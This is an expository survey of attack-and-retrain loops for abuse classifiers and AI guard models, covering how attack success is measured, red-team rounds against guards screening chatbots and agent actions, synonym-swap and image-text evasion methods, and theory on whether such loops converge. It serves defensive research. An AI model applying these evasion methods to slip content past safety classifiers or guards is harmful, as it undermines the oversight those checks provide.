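# Repeated adversarial training of abuse classifiers: do attack-and-retrain rounds converge?

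## How an attack-and-retrain loop works and what convergence means

An abuse classifier is a model that labels content as harmful or acceptable under a written policy. Social media platforms use these classifiers to find hate speech, threats and harassment in posts, comments and images. AI developers use them as guard models, which screen the inputs or outputs of another AI system, such as a chatbot. Most abuse classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts the network's numerical parameters so that its outputs match, as closely as possible, the labels that people gave to a large set of examples.

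A classifier can pass harmful content (a false negative) or flag acceptable content (a false positive). *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) collects known causes of both. Misspellings, digits in place of letters and sarcasm get hateful posts past a classifier, while reclaimed slurs and posts that quote hate to answer it cause false positives.

People who want to post abuse look for messages that a classifier misses, and developers have tried to find those messages first. In each round, developers recruit or build an attacker, collect the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, retrain it on them, and give the attacker the new version. After many rounds, attackers might rarely be able to fool the classifier, or they might keep finding new tricks that developers have to add to the training data. It takes care to tell these outcomes apart because researchers use "convergence"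 to describe several different quantities.

### One round, step by step

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes an early loop of this kind for offensive language. The researchers started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe, and they saw its verdict after each try. Once the classifier had marked 1,000 of these messages as safe, the researchers mixed them with safe ones, retrained the classifier, and had the workers attack the new version. They did this three times.

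The attacker can also be a program. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) includes one such attack, which appends ten tokens (word fragments) to a text. It is a white-box attack because it uses the classifier's own gradients to choose the tokens. The attack space is the set of changes or new inputs open to an attacker. The crowdworkers could send any message they could think of, while this program could only add ten tokens to the end of a given text.

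After the attack, the labels are checked so that retraining doesn't teach the classifier the attackers' mistakes. An attacker who softens an insult until nobody would object to it has found no error, so a changed input counts only if it still deserves its original label, a requirement known as label preservation. Newly written inputs need a check too. Vidgen and colleagues had a second annotator look at every entry in their first round; 1,011 disputed entries went to experts, who threw out 385. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) used a stricter check on a different task, judging whether a sentence follows from a passage. At least three workers relabelled each example without seeing the writer's label, and the example was kept only if all three agreed or, after a split, four out of five did.

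The loop consists of two updates. Write θₜ for the classifier's parameters after round t, D₀ for the original training data, and Aₜ for the checked and labelled inputs from round t. Then:

Aₜ = Attack(θₜ₋₁)

θₜ = Train(D₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₜ)

In the first line, the attacker searches the attack space for inputs that the previous round's classifier gets wrong. In the second, training looks for parameters that give a low average error on the pooled data. Image researchers usually combine both lines into a single min-max objective. With human attackers, the two steps happen far apart in time. Vidgen and colleagues took almost four months to complete four rounds.

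The second line describes cumulative training, in which the developer retrains on the data of all rounds so far. Training on the latest round alone, Train(Aₜ), takes less computation but risks forgetting, where the classifier gets worse at detecting earlier attacks. Suppose that attackers use misspellings in round 1 and sarcasm in round 2. A classifier retrained only on the sarcasm may start to miss misspellings, so the attackers return to them in round 3, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Vidgen and colleagues measured this effect using macro F1, a 0-to-100 score that gives hateful and acceptable entries equal weight. On test entries from round 1, a classifier trained on round 3 alone scored 72.7, while one trained on all data through round 3 scored 92.0. On round 4 entries, which were in neither classifier's training data, the gap was much smaller, 73.2 against 76.0.

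With cumulative training, the newest attacks make up a shrinking share of the attack data, down to a tenth after ten rounds of equal size. Each retraining may therefore shift the classifier less than the one before, and a curve can flatten for that reason alone. Vidgen and colleagues tuned the mix, at one point repeating the newest round's data a hundred times. Howe and colleagues add 200 attacked examples to a pool each round and draw a fixed 1,000 training examples from the pool and from clean data. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting data with a model in the loop, recommends training and testing on both adversarial and ordinary examples.

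### What the attack success rate counts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of an attacker's inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers who study human attackers also call it the model error rate or the fooling rate. Studies differ in which inputs they count in the denominator. Vidgen and colleagues divide by all entries that annotators submitted. Howe and colleagues count only examples that the classifier got right before the attack, because otherwise a mistake on the attacked version might reflect an inability to classify the example at all rather than a lack of robustness.

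The attack success rate can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured over all inputs or only those the classifier originally caught. Suppose a classifier misses 20 of 200 unaltered harmful posts. An attacker then alters all 200, and 75 pass, made up of the original 20 and 55 new ones. The success rate is 75/200, or 37.5%, over all the posts, but 55/180, or 30.6%, over those originally caught. If retraining then teaches the classifier to catch only the 20 original misses, the 37.5% figure falls even though the classifier is no more resistant to the attack.

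The number of tries matters even more. Dinan and colleagues gave workers two tries for each point they could earn. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a 30% chance becomes 51% with two tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found published comparisons of attacks on chatbots that set a single-try success rate beside a best-of-392 rate. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds about 98% of the time. Success rates from successive rounds are comparable only if the attacker gets the same number of tries in each.

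Labelling errors can keep the measured attack success rate above zero even when every attack fails. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as hα + e(1 − α), where α is the true success rate, h is the chance that the judge recognises a real success, and e is the chance that the judge counts a failure as a success. With h = 0.9 and e = 0.1, a true rate of zero is measured as 10% on average. If the measured rate levels off at 10% across rounds, the remaining successes may therefore all be labelling errors, with nothing left to fix in the classifier.

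### The false positive rate

The attack success rate means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable content that the classifier flags. A classifier that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero because no abuse gets past it.

The results of Dinan and colleagues show this trade-off. Their workers attacked in one direction only, by submitting offensive messages. On the ordinary Wikipedia test set, the share of offensive comments that the classifier caught rose from 81.5% before the first round to 86.1% after the third, while the share of flagged comments that really were offensive fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. For every 1,000 offensive comments, the classifier caught about 45 more but wrongly flagged about 346 safe comments, up from 141. Attacking in both directions helps, since the loop then also collects acceptable posts that set off false alarms, but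 it doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. Vidgen and colleagues attacked in both directions, and the classifier from their first round still got worse at recognising acceptable posts in HateCheck, a fixed suite of test posts, before later versions recovered.

Recent work on guard models usually includes the second measure. *RvB* (2026) reports that false positives stayed low through four rounds. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports over-refusal alongside every attack success rate. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) pits an evolving attacker against a guard that approves or rejects an AI agent's actions. It also scores every version of the guard on harmless tasks, because otherwise a guard that rejected everything would look optimal.

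### Four meanings of convergence

In each round, attackers search afresh for errors in the current classifier. Convergence most often means that their success rate settles, so that they eventually succeed about as often as in the previous round. The rate can settle at 30% or near zero, but the classifier is hard to fool only if it settles near zero. A few rounds without improvement are enough to establish a plateau, but not convergence.

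Accuracy can also level off on an outside test that stays the same every round and, ideally, is built independently of the attackers. Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because performance on their validation data had begun to saturate. Scores on a fixed test can be compared across rounds, unlike scores on fresh attacks, but the test can only reveal errors that its writers thought of.

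Some researchers instead measure whether each successful attack takes more effort than in earlier rounds. *Dynabench* expects the expense of collecting fooling examples to grow over successive rounds. The simplest measure, attempts per success, is the inverse of the attack success rate, so it adds no information. Measuring time or computing power does add information, because an attacker can hold the success rate steady by working harder on each attempt. Howe and colleagues record how much computation an attack needs to reach a 2% success rate. If that figure rises with every round, the classifier is still improving, even if a determined attacker always gets through eventually. If it stops rising, the computation an attacker needs stays the same from round to round.

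Game theory supplies the most demanding meaning, an equilibrium in which neither side can gain by changing strategy. Let S(a, g) be the success rate of attack strategy a against classifier g. A pair (a\*, g\*) is an equilibrium if, for every alternative a and g,

S(a, g\*) ≤ S(a\*, g\*) ≤ S(a\*, g).

The loop has converged when it reaches an attack a\* and a classifier g\* such that no other attack does better against g\* and no other classifier does better against a\*. A flat curve of attack success does not establish this. Man and colleagues ran every saved attacker against every saved guard and found that average success fell from 51.0% to 32.7% over the first two guard updates, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Yet each new attacker still did better than its predecessor against the current guard, by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points. These gains are small (one of the 65 training scenarios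 is worth about 1.5 points), and the figures come from the scenarios used in training. Even an exact equilibrium among the saved versions would cover only strategies already tried.

A single experiment can converge in one sense but not in another. *CHASE* (2026) describes its defender as converging because the average harm score on five held-out types of attack, which supplied no training data, fell from 0.272 to 0.162 to 0.115 over three iterations. Meanwhile, the training attacker's raw success rate rose, but the quality of its successes collapsed because it could no longer get past the defender while keeping the request's harmful intent intact. Three harm scores, even with shrinking steps between them, are also weak evidence that the score is approaching a limit.

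### Reading a flat curve

Consider an invented study with 200 attempts in every round.

| Round | Successes | Attack success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 68 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 56 | 28% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 55 | 27.5% | 3.6 |

The curve appears to have levelled off at its lowest point, but chance alone could be masking a real rise or fall. With 200 attempts a round, the difference between the last two rates has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

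Even if the number of successful attacks has really levelled off, the cause may be unclear. The classifier may have reached a limit, so that the last retraining did nothing, perhaps because avoiding the remaining errors requires knowledge of the world that a model of its size lacks. Or the retraining may have worked while the attackers improved just as fast. After three rounds of practice, people know what fools a classifier, so they can succeed 55 times against a better model, just as novices could against a worse one. The organisers may also have changed the instructions between rounds, say by asking for subtler material, which would make the task harder for the classifier even if the attackers were no more skilled.

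A frozen copy of the original model, θ₀, helps to separate these cases. In every round, the same attackers, under the same instructions, also make 200 attempts against it. If 130 of these attempts succeed in round 3 and 150 in round 4, the attacks have grown stronger, and the current classifier must have improved to hold them to 55 successes. If the number of successes against θ₀ is also flat, the attacks are no stronger than before and the classifier has stopped improving.

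Dinan and colleagues came close to this design, because from round 2 on their workers had to beat the original classifier and the latest one with the same message. The original classifier let through 74.3% of submitted messages in round 1, 75.8% in round 2 and 83.2% in round 3. The latest one let through 31.7% in round 2 and 19.1% in round 3. So the attacks got somewhat stronger, but the classifier improved by more. Wallace and colleagues assigned separate groups of workers to a frozen model and an updated one. The fooling rate stayed roughly constant against the frozen model and fell against the updated one. In *Peer Pressure*, the attacker is also a trained model. Its success rate against an outside guard that took no part in the loop rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. Against the current guard, the rate stayed within a band even though both the attacker and the guard were still learning.

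Once attackers beat the frozen model nearly every time, it cannot measure further progress, and a later version has to replace it. It also cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of new instructions, since both raise the attackers' score against it. Separating them requires keeping some attackers on the old instructions. Vidgen and colleagues, whose error rates of 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% look much like the invented series, had no such group. Their annotators gained experience throughout, and the instructions changed every round: a list of known weak points in round 2, real hateful posts to imitate in round 3, and an assigned target group for each annotator in round 4.

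## How text and multimodal attacks differ from image attacks

Researchers developed adversarial training (training a model on attacked inputs) mostly with image classifiers. Their experiments show in detail what happens when attack and retraining alternate many thousands of times. But the attacks in those experiments follow rules that someone posting abuse can ignore, so the results only partly apply to abuse classifiers.

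### The min-max objective

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out the method that most later image work builds on. They first fix the set of changes that an attacker may make to any image. Usually, each colour value may change by at most a small amount ε. Researchers call such an attack norm-bounded because the limit applies to a norm, a measure of the change's size. The norm here is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with ε set at 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

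Training then looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, x is an image, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change. The loss L grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and E is the average over all images. The inner maximum is the attack, which is the worst permitted change to each image. The outer minimum is the defence, which searches for parameters that keep the loss low under that change. If the loss at the solution is close to zero, no permitted change makes the classifier mislabel an image, however the attacker searches for it, a guarantee that retraining on a list of past attacks does not give.

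Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For each of the image's 3,072 colour values, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The attack moves every value one step in that direction, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2 during training, starting from a random point in the permitted range. A colour value that begins at 100 and rises at every step would reach 114, but the limit keeps it at 108.

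The classifier then learns from the altered images, and the next batch begins. Each training step is in effect a small attack-and-retrain round, with a new attack on the current parameters. No person checks the labels, and old attacks don't accumulate. This is slower than ordinary image training but faster than using human attackers. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

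Gradient search can stop at a change that does more damage than similar changes but less than the worst possible one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were nearly identical, which suggests that other gradient attacks wouldn't do much better. Rare, isolated changes could still do far more damage.

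### What repeated optimisation achieved on images

The loss on attacked training images fell steadily in these experiments, so the optimisation worked. But the finished CIFAR-10 network labelled only 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% when the images were unaltered.

The result also depended on the attack used in training. When the researchers trained against a fast one-step attack at full strength, the network overfitted to that attack and showed no resistance to PGD. The one-step attack's success rate alone would have made the network look robust.

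Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a second way the training curve misleads. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and measured the error on attacked test images during training. The error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this robust overfitting. Stopping training early matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods published since Mądry and colleagues' work.

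In theory, large networks can avoid robust overfitting. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, if the classes are far enough apart and the data are good. They also conclude that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable. For abuse classifiers, the practical risk is greatest in automated loops that attack the same posts in every round. These loops need to be tested on a separate set of posts to detect when further training starts to do harm.

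Progress over the years has also slowed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores image models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. On its CIFAR-10 table, an ordinarily trained network gets 0% and Mądry and colleagues' network gets 44.0%. The record rose to 59.5% with a 2019 entry, then to 65.9% in 2020, 66.6% in 2021, 71.1% in 2023 and 73.7% in 2024. The 2024 entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still first in April 2026. On its table for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model is from 2023 and gets 42.7%.

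A lack of new entries may explain part of this plateau. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) finds that none of the 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 category was published after 2024. A higher score also does not always mean a more robust model. The runner-up on the leaderboard is the 2024 record holder with an extra operation added after training. It scored 75.3% against AutoAttack, an apparent record, but only 73.1% once testers used an attack that works around the added operation. The leaderboard's organisers expected such cases, and in *RobustBench* they invite outsiders to submit attacks adapted to a particular model.

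### Limits on scaling

Larger models and more computation improve robustness only slightly. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 models and selected the most robust one at each level of computation. Accuracy under attack grew roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise an accuracy of 70%, for example, to about 71.6%.

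Some of that slowness came from inefficient training. Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one point with the same computation and less than a third of the parameters, mainly by training a smaller network on more images. They then fitted a formula for the loss,

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, against somewhat more than 10²¹ for their record model. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is a rough guide at best.

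To find the reason for the predicted ceiling, three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record model. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. Some had become unrecognisable, and others now plainly showed an object of a different class. If people would also recognise every image that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The panel was very small, but the match suggests that much of the ceiling comes from the benchmark's labels. But removing the invalid images raised the model's score only from 73.7% to 79.5%, so they don't explain most of its current errors.

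More recent studies also find that gains from scale come slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data cut attack success by 3.2% on average, and ten times more parameters cut it by 13.4%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) instead tests extra computation while the model processes an input. It finds large gains under attack if earlier training lets the model use that computation, though the experiments mostly cover smaller models that take images and text.

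Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel could find the accuracy of the same architecture without adversarial training, and the robust versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. In an abuse classifier, some of the additional errors would be false positives.

### From pixels to words

The image results rest on an attack space with several convenient properties, most of which disappear when the attacker writes text.

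| | Norm-bounded image attack | Text attack | Image-text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Colour values, which can move by tiny amounts | Characters, words or the whole message | Pixels, words, text inside the image, or the pairing |
| Limits | One number, fixed before training | Open-ended unless researchers impose a list | Open-ended, including new combinations |
| Does the label still hold? | Assumed from the small size of the change | Needs human judgement | Needs human judgement of the pair |
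| Search | Follow the gradient | Propose a change and test it | Either, depending on the part |

A short sentence has far fewer possible variants than even a small image, so the number of variants is not the difficulty with text. A 32×32 colour image contains 3,072 values. If each can stay the same or change by up to 8 whole levels in either direction, it has 17 options, and the image has 17³⁰⁷² variants, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. A 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ variants, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Testing all the sentence's variants at a million per second would still take about 21 million years, but if the attacker may replace at most two words, there are only 19,201. A developer can test them all and know for certain whether any of them fools the classifier, which isn't possible for the image.

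The image is easier to search because its values can change gradually. A small change to a pixel has a small, fairly predictable effect, and one gradient calculation gives a useful direction for all 3,072 values at once. A language model also represents each token as a list of numbers, so a gradient exists for text, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any token. Even the gradient-guided attack of Howe and colleagues has to submit real tokens. Human attackers have no gradient and work entirely by trial and error.

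Trial and error can still be quick. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examines two programs that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. One of them, TextFooler, ranks the words by importance and replaces them one after another. With its usual settings, it changed the classification of 91.1% of film reviews, using 77 queries to the classifier on average. The other program uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines altered texts and selects among them. It reached 95.0% but needed about 3,200 queries. A program that tries only a tiny fraction of the possible rewordings can therefore succeed on more than 90% of reviews, if its swaps count as valid.

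The limits on the attacker also differ. Image researchers fix the perturbation limit ε before training, so every training step draws attacks from the same set. Text researchers can do the same by fixing a list of substitutes, and a plateau then means roughly what it does for images, that training has stopped improving the classifier against that list. People who post abuse aren't restricted to a list and can misspell, paraphrase, change language, allude to something only their readers know, or write a new message. Even a familiar trick may fall outside the training data if, for example, a string that always came at the end of a post now comes at the beginning. Attack success can therefore jump after several rounds of stable results without the classifier having become any worse.

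### Label preservation

Researchers use a norm bound in place of human judgement. They assume that a change within the bound is too small to turn a picture of a horse into a picture of something else, so they reuse the original label. The 727 invalid images show that this assumption sometimes fails, but they were only about 7% of a test set of 10,000.

The assumption is much less justified for text. Morris and colleagues point out that two different sequences of text are never indistinguishable, so a text attack needs some other definition of an acceptable change. They propose four kinds of constraint: the change keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, alters few characters, or doesn't look suspicious to a reader. An attack may combine these as its setting requires.

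People then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the two programs' changes preserved the meaning of the original. A rating of 4 meant "agree", but TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic program's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which the program counted as a successful attack, though a human reader might well agree with the new label.

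Next, the researchers tightened TextFooler's automatic checks on similarity and grammar until human ratings reached about 4. Its success rate across five datasets dropped from 85–95% to 5–15%. On film reviews, the genetic algorithm under the same strict rules used more than 160 times as many queries as TextFooler's own search, but succeeded on 12.0% of reviews instead of 10.6%. For these synonym attacks, the rules about valid changes mattered far more than the quality of the search. The strict checks probably also reject some valid substitutions, so the low figures are not a reliable measure of the true rate of valid attacks.

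Other checks on word-swapping attacks point the same way:

- *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examines four common ways of choosing substitutes and finds that many of the words are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that programs look up synonyms without regard to which sense of a word the sentence uses.
- *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) criticises attacks that let a language model suggest words for a gap. Such words fit the context, but "wonderful" and "dreadful" often fit the same gap.
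- *Double Perturbation* (2021) had annotators judge the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of original texts, but for only 71% of the texts that a program had constructed to be vulnerable to the swap.

The last of these tests suits a classifier best because it checks whether the correct label stays the same, rather than the overall meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. With abuse, the opposite is common, because a writer can swap one insult for another with a quite different meaning and the post still breaks the policy.

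If nobody checks the labels, invalid changes end up in the training data. For example, a program may replace a post's only insult with a mild word, but the post keeps its "harmful" label. The next classifier then learns to flag mild posts, which lowers the measured attack success rate but raises the false positive rate.

Morris and colleagues ran a single round of this kind of retraining on one dataset of film reviews. The original TextFooler produced 7,382 altered training examples, and the strict version produced 825. Training on the larger set slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while training on the smaller set did not. Neither set made the classifier significantly more robust when the researchers attacked it again. They note that an earlier study of TextFooler found a benefit from retraining.

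### Which rules real attackers follow

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether real attackers have to stay within a norm bound. They describe five sets of rules. Under the first and strictest, the attacker receives a random example and may make only undetectable changes. Under the second, the changes may be visible as long as the example's content survives. The third allows any input that looks genuine, and the fourth allows any input that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement. The fifth has no restrictions.

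The researchers looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no convincing case. Even if an attacker did need them, the norm would describe them poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet it changes many colour values by large amounts and so falls far outside the usual limit.

Most people who post abuse fall under the payload rule. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll", who wants to get any objectionable material at all onto a social network. The troll has no original to stay close to, and doesn't mind if readers notice the tricks as long as they understand the message. Someone who wants to spread a particular compromising photograph has less freedom, because the victim must remain recognisable, but can still crop the picture, recolour it or put a frame around it.

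The order of moves matters too. If attackers settle on a method that doesn't depend on the classifier, such as a fixed set of misspellings, their inputs follow a stable pattern, and a developer can collect samples and train on them. Gilmer and colleagues regard this as a large advantage for the defender. There is no stable pattern to learn if attackers adapt their method to the current classifier. Each round of retraining responds to the previous round's attacks, so it works best against attackers who keep using the same method. The min-max objective requires a classifier that withstands every permitted attack before anyone has tried it.

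### What image-text content adds

Many abusive posts combine a picture with words. A caption about taking out the rubbish is harmless over a photograph of dustbins, and a photograph of refugees arriving at a station is harmless with a news caption. The rubbish caption over the photograph of refugees is dehumanising, but a classifier that checks the text and the image separately finds nothing wrong with either.

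More training can't fix a classifier that only adds up separate scores for picture and caption. Suppose it gives each picture a score p and each caption a score c, and flags a post when p + c exceeds a threshold T. Suppose also that picture 1 is harmful with caption 1 and picture 2 is harmful with caption 2, but the other two combinations are acceptable. To catch both harmful posts, the classifier needs p₁ + c₁ > T and p₂ + c₂ > T, so the four scores must total more than 2T. To pass both acceptable posts, it needs p₁ + c₂ ≤ T and p₂ + c₁ ≤ T, so the same four scores must total at most 2T, which is impossible if both harmful posts are caught. Attack success on such posts would level off after a few rounds because of the classifier's design, and only a model that processes picture and words together could do better.

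An attacker can change an image-text post in four places:

- The pixels. Here the norm-bounded attacks from image research apply directly, if the attacker has access to the model's gradients or to a similar model.
- The accompanying words, with all the options of a text attack.
- The text inside the image. A new font or position alters thousands of colour values and leaves the message as it was, while a few altered pixels can turn one letter into another and change what the words mean. A limit on pixel changes therefore says little about whether the label still holds.
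- The pairing. The attacker leaves both parts exactly as they are and combines them differently. Measured part by part, the size of the change is zero.

New pairings also increase the amount of labelling needed. A thousand pictures and a thousand captions need 2,000 judgements if reviewers can assess them separately, but they form a million pairs. Most of those pairs are meaningless or harmless, and similarity scores for the separate parts can't identify the harmful ones. Experiments on memes could test whether repeated rounds of training can keep up with attackers who recombine material in this way.

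Gilmer and colleagues describe an early real-world example in which email spammers put their advertisements into image attachments designed to get past automatic filters. The spammers made these images from scratch, so they did not have to perturb an original picture or keep the result similar to one.

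## What theory says about repeated rounds

Loops with human attackers are slow and expensive, so few run for more than a handful of rounds. Theorists can study as many rounds as they like, and they have to state their assumptions, which makes it easier to see why a loop stalls. Some treat the loop as a learning problem, in which annotators repeatedly give the classifier its own errors to train on. Others treat it as a game between an attacker and a defender who respond to each other's moves.

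### Errors after three rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, study datasets that grow as annotators add examples that fool the current model. In their model, D is a fixed distribution of the posts that matter, and each post has one correct label. Training on any mix of posts produces a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of that mix. (This ε is an error rate, not the limit on pixel changes from image research.) Annotators then find every post in D that the classifier gets wrong. The next training mix gives equal weight to the original data and to each classifier's errors so far:

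Dₜ₊₁ = mix(D₀, E₀, E₁, …, Eₜ)

Here D₀ is the original data and Eₜ is the set of posts in D that classifier t gets wrong. This is cumulative training under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and annotators who overlook nothing. The aim is an error rate on D far below ε, because the last few per cent of errors may include the posts that matter most in practice.

If training were perfect (ε = 0), each classifier would be right on every post in its training mix. The mix contains all earlier errors, so no two classifiers would be wrong about the same post, and a majority vote of three would always be right.

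Real training leaves some errors, and then the classifiers can share a few. Take ε = 0.1 and suppose that the original data matches D:

- The first classifier is wrong on at most 10% of posts.
- Half of the second classifier's training mix consists of the first one's errors. It may get 10% of the whole mix wrong, so it gets at most 20% of that half wrong. The two classifiers are therefore both wrong on at most 20% of 10%, or 2%, of posts.
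- The third classifier's mix has three equal parts, and it gets at most 30% of any part wrong. It shares errors with the first classifier on at most 3% of posts. The second may be wrong on up to 20% of posts overall, so the third shares errors with it on at most 6%.

The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong, which is at most 2% + 3% + 6% = 11% of posts. In general, the bound is 11ε². Shirali and colleagues describe this as an error of order ε², which leaves out the constant. At ε = 0.1, including the constant raises the bound from 1% to 11%, slightly worse than the first classifier's 10% error. The worst cases for the three terms can't all happen together, so the true error is lower, but the theorem becomes useful only for smaller ε. At ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.11%, about a ninth of the first classifier's 1%.

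The guarantee also applies only to a vote among the classifiers. Developers usually deploy the latest classifier by itself, and the theoretical guarantees for it are much weaker. The original data falls from a third of the mix in round three to a tenth in round ten, so a classifier could meet its target on the mix while making more errors on ordinary posts.

### Why more rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also prove that some sequences of classifiers never get below an error of ε²/8, however many rounds follow. For ε = 0.1, that is 0.00125, or one post in 800.

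Their proof constructs such a sequence. In an example with 800 equally common posts and 20 classifiers, each classifier gets 20 posts wrong, one that all the classifiers get wrong and 19 that only it gets wrong. Every classifier meets the training target. It is wrong on 2.5% of the original data and on 5% of any earlier classifier's errors, since it shares one of those 20 posts. The shared post grows to about 5% of the training mix, forty times its original share, but a classifier can still get it wrong and stay within the 10% error that training allows. Any vote of these classifiers gets the shared post wrong.

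From round 21 on, the sequence can reuse old classifiers. A reused classifier repeats all its old errors, but there is always one whose old errors make up at most 5% of the mix. That classifier gets at most 5% of the rest wrong, so it stays within the 10% target, and the shared post is misclassified indefinitely. The theorem holds for any weighting of whole rounds, so changing those weights, as Vidgen and colleagues did when they repeated their newest data, doesn't remove the floor.

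The theorem proves that a bad sequence can exist, but it doesn't prove that training will produce one. It also allows more progress after round three than "order ε²" suggests, because 11ε² is 88 times ε²/8. A fourth or fifth round could still reduce the error by a large factor without contradicting either result. However, the theorems do rule out a guarantee that error falls towards zero if the loop continues.

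### Contested labels

Both results assume that every post has a correct label that the classifier could learn. Shirali and colleagues also consider the case where a share δ of posts has random labels, as a rough model of content on which annotators disagree. No classifier can be right about more than half of these posts on average, so they keep appearing among the errors.

Suppose that 10% of posts have random labels and that training adds at most 2 percentage points of avoidable error. The first classifier gets half of the contested posts wrong, which is 5% of all posts, and at most another 2% from the rest. At least five-sevenths of the errors that annotators return are therefore contested posts. The next training mix is half original data and half errors, so contested posts rise from 10% to at least 41% of it. The general formula for this first step is

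δ₁ ≥ δ/2 + 1/(2(1 + 2ε/δ)).

By the theorem, contested posts remain a substantial share of the mix for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. The classifier then has fewer clear examples to learn from and can get worse at judging posts that nobody disputes. A developer could mistake this decline for attackers getting better. Strict agreement rules, such as the one Wallace and colleagues used, should weaken the effect by removing many contested examples before retraining, but they also remove borderline posts that the classifier will still have to judge after deployment.

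### Designs that go below the floor

A more elaborate loop can reduce the error from order ε² to order ε³. In the layered design of Shirali and colleagues, the developer runs three rounds, combines the three classifiers by vote, and collects the errors of that vote. A second set of three rounds starts from a mix that includes these errors, and a third set adds the errors of the second vote. The final classifier is a vote of the three votes, so the design requires training nine classifiers.

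The constants again matter more than the exponents at high error rates:

| Error on D | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote after three rounds, at most 11ε² | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| Floor for any number of rounds, ε²/8 | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| Layered design, at most 543ε³ | 0.543 | 0.000543 |
| Floor for the layered design, ε³/2 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

The layered guarantee is the better one only when ε is below about 2%. At 10%, it allows a classifier to be wrong more than half the time. The sets of rounds also have to run one after another, because separate teams working in parallel might find the same weaknesses.

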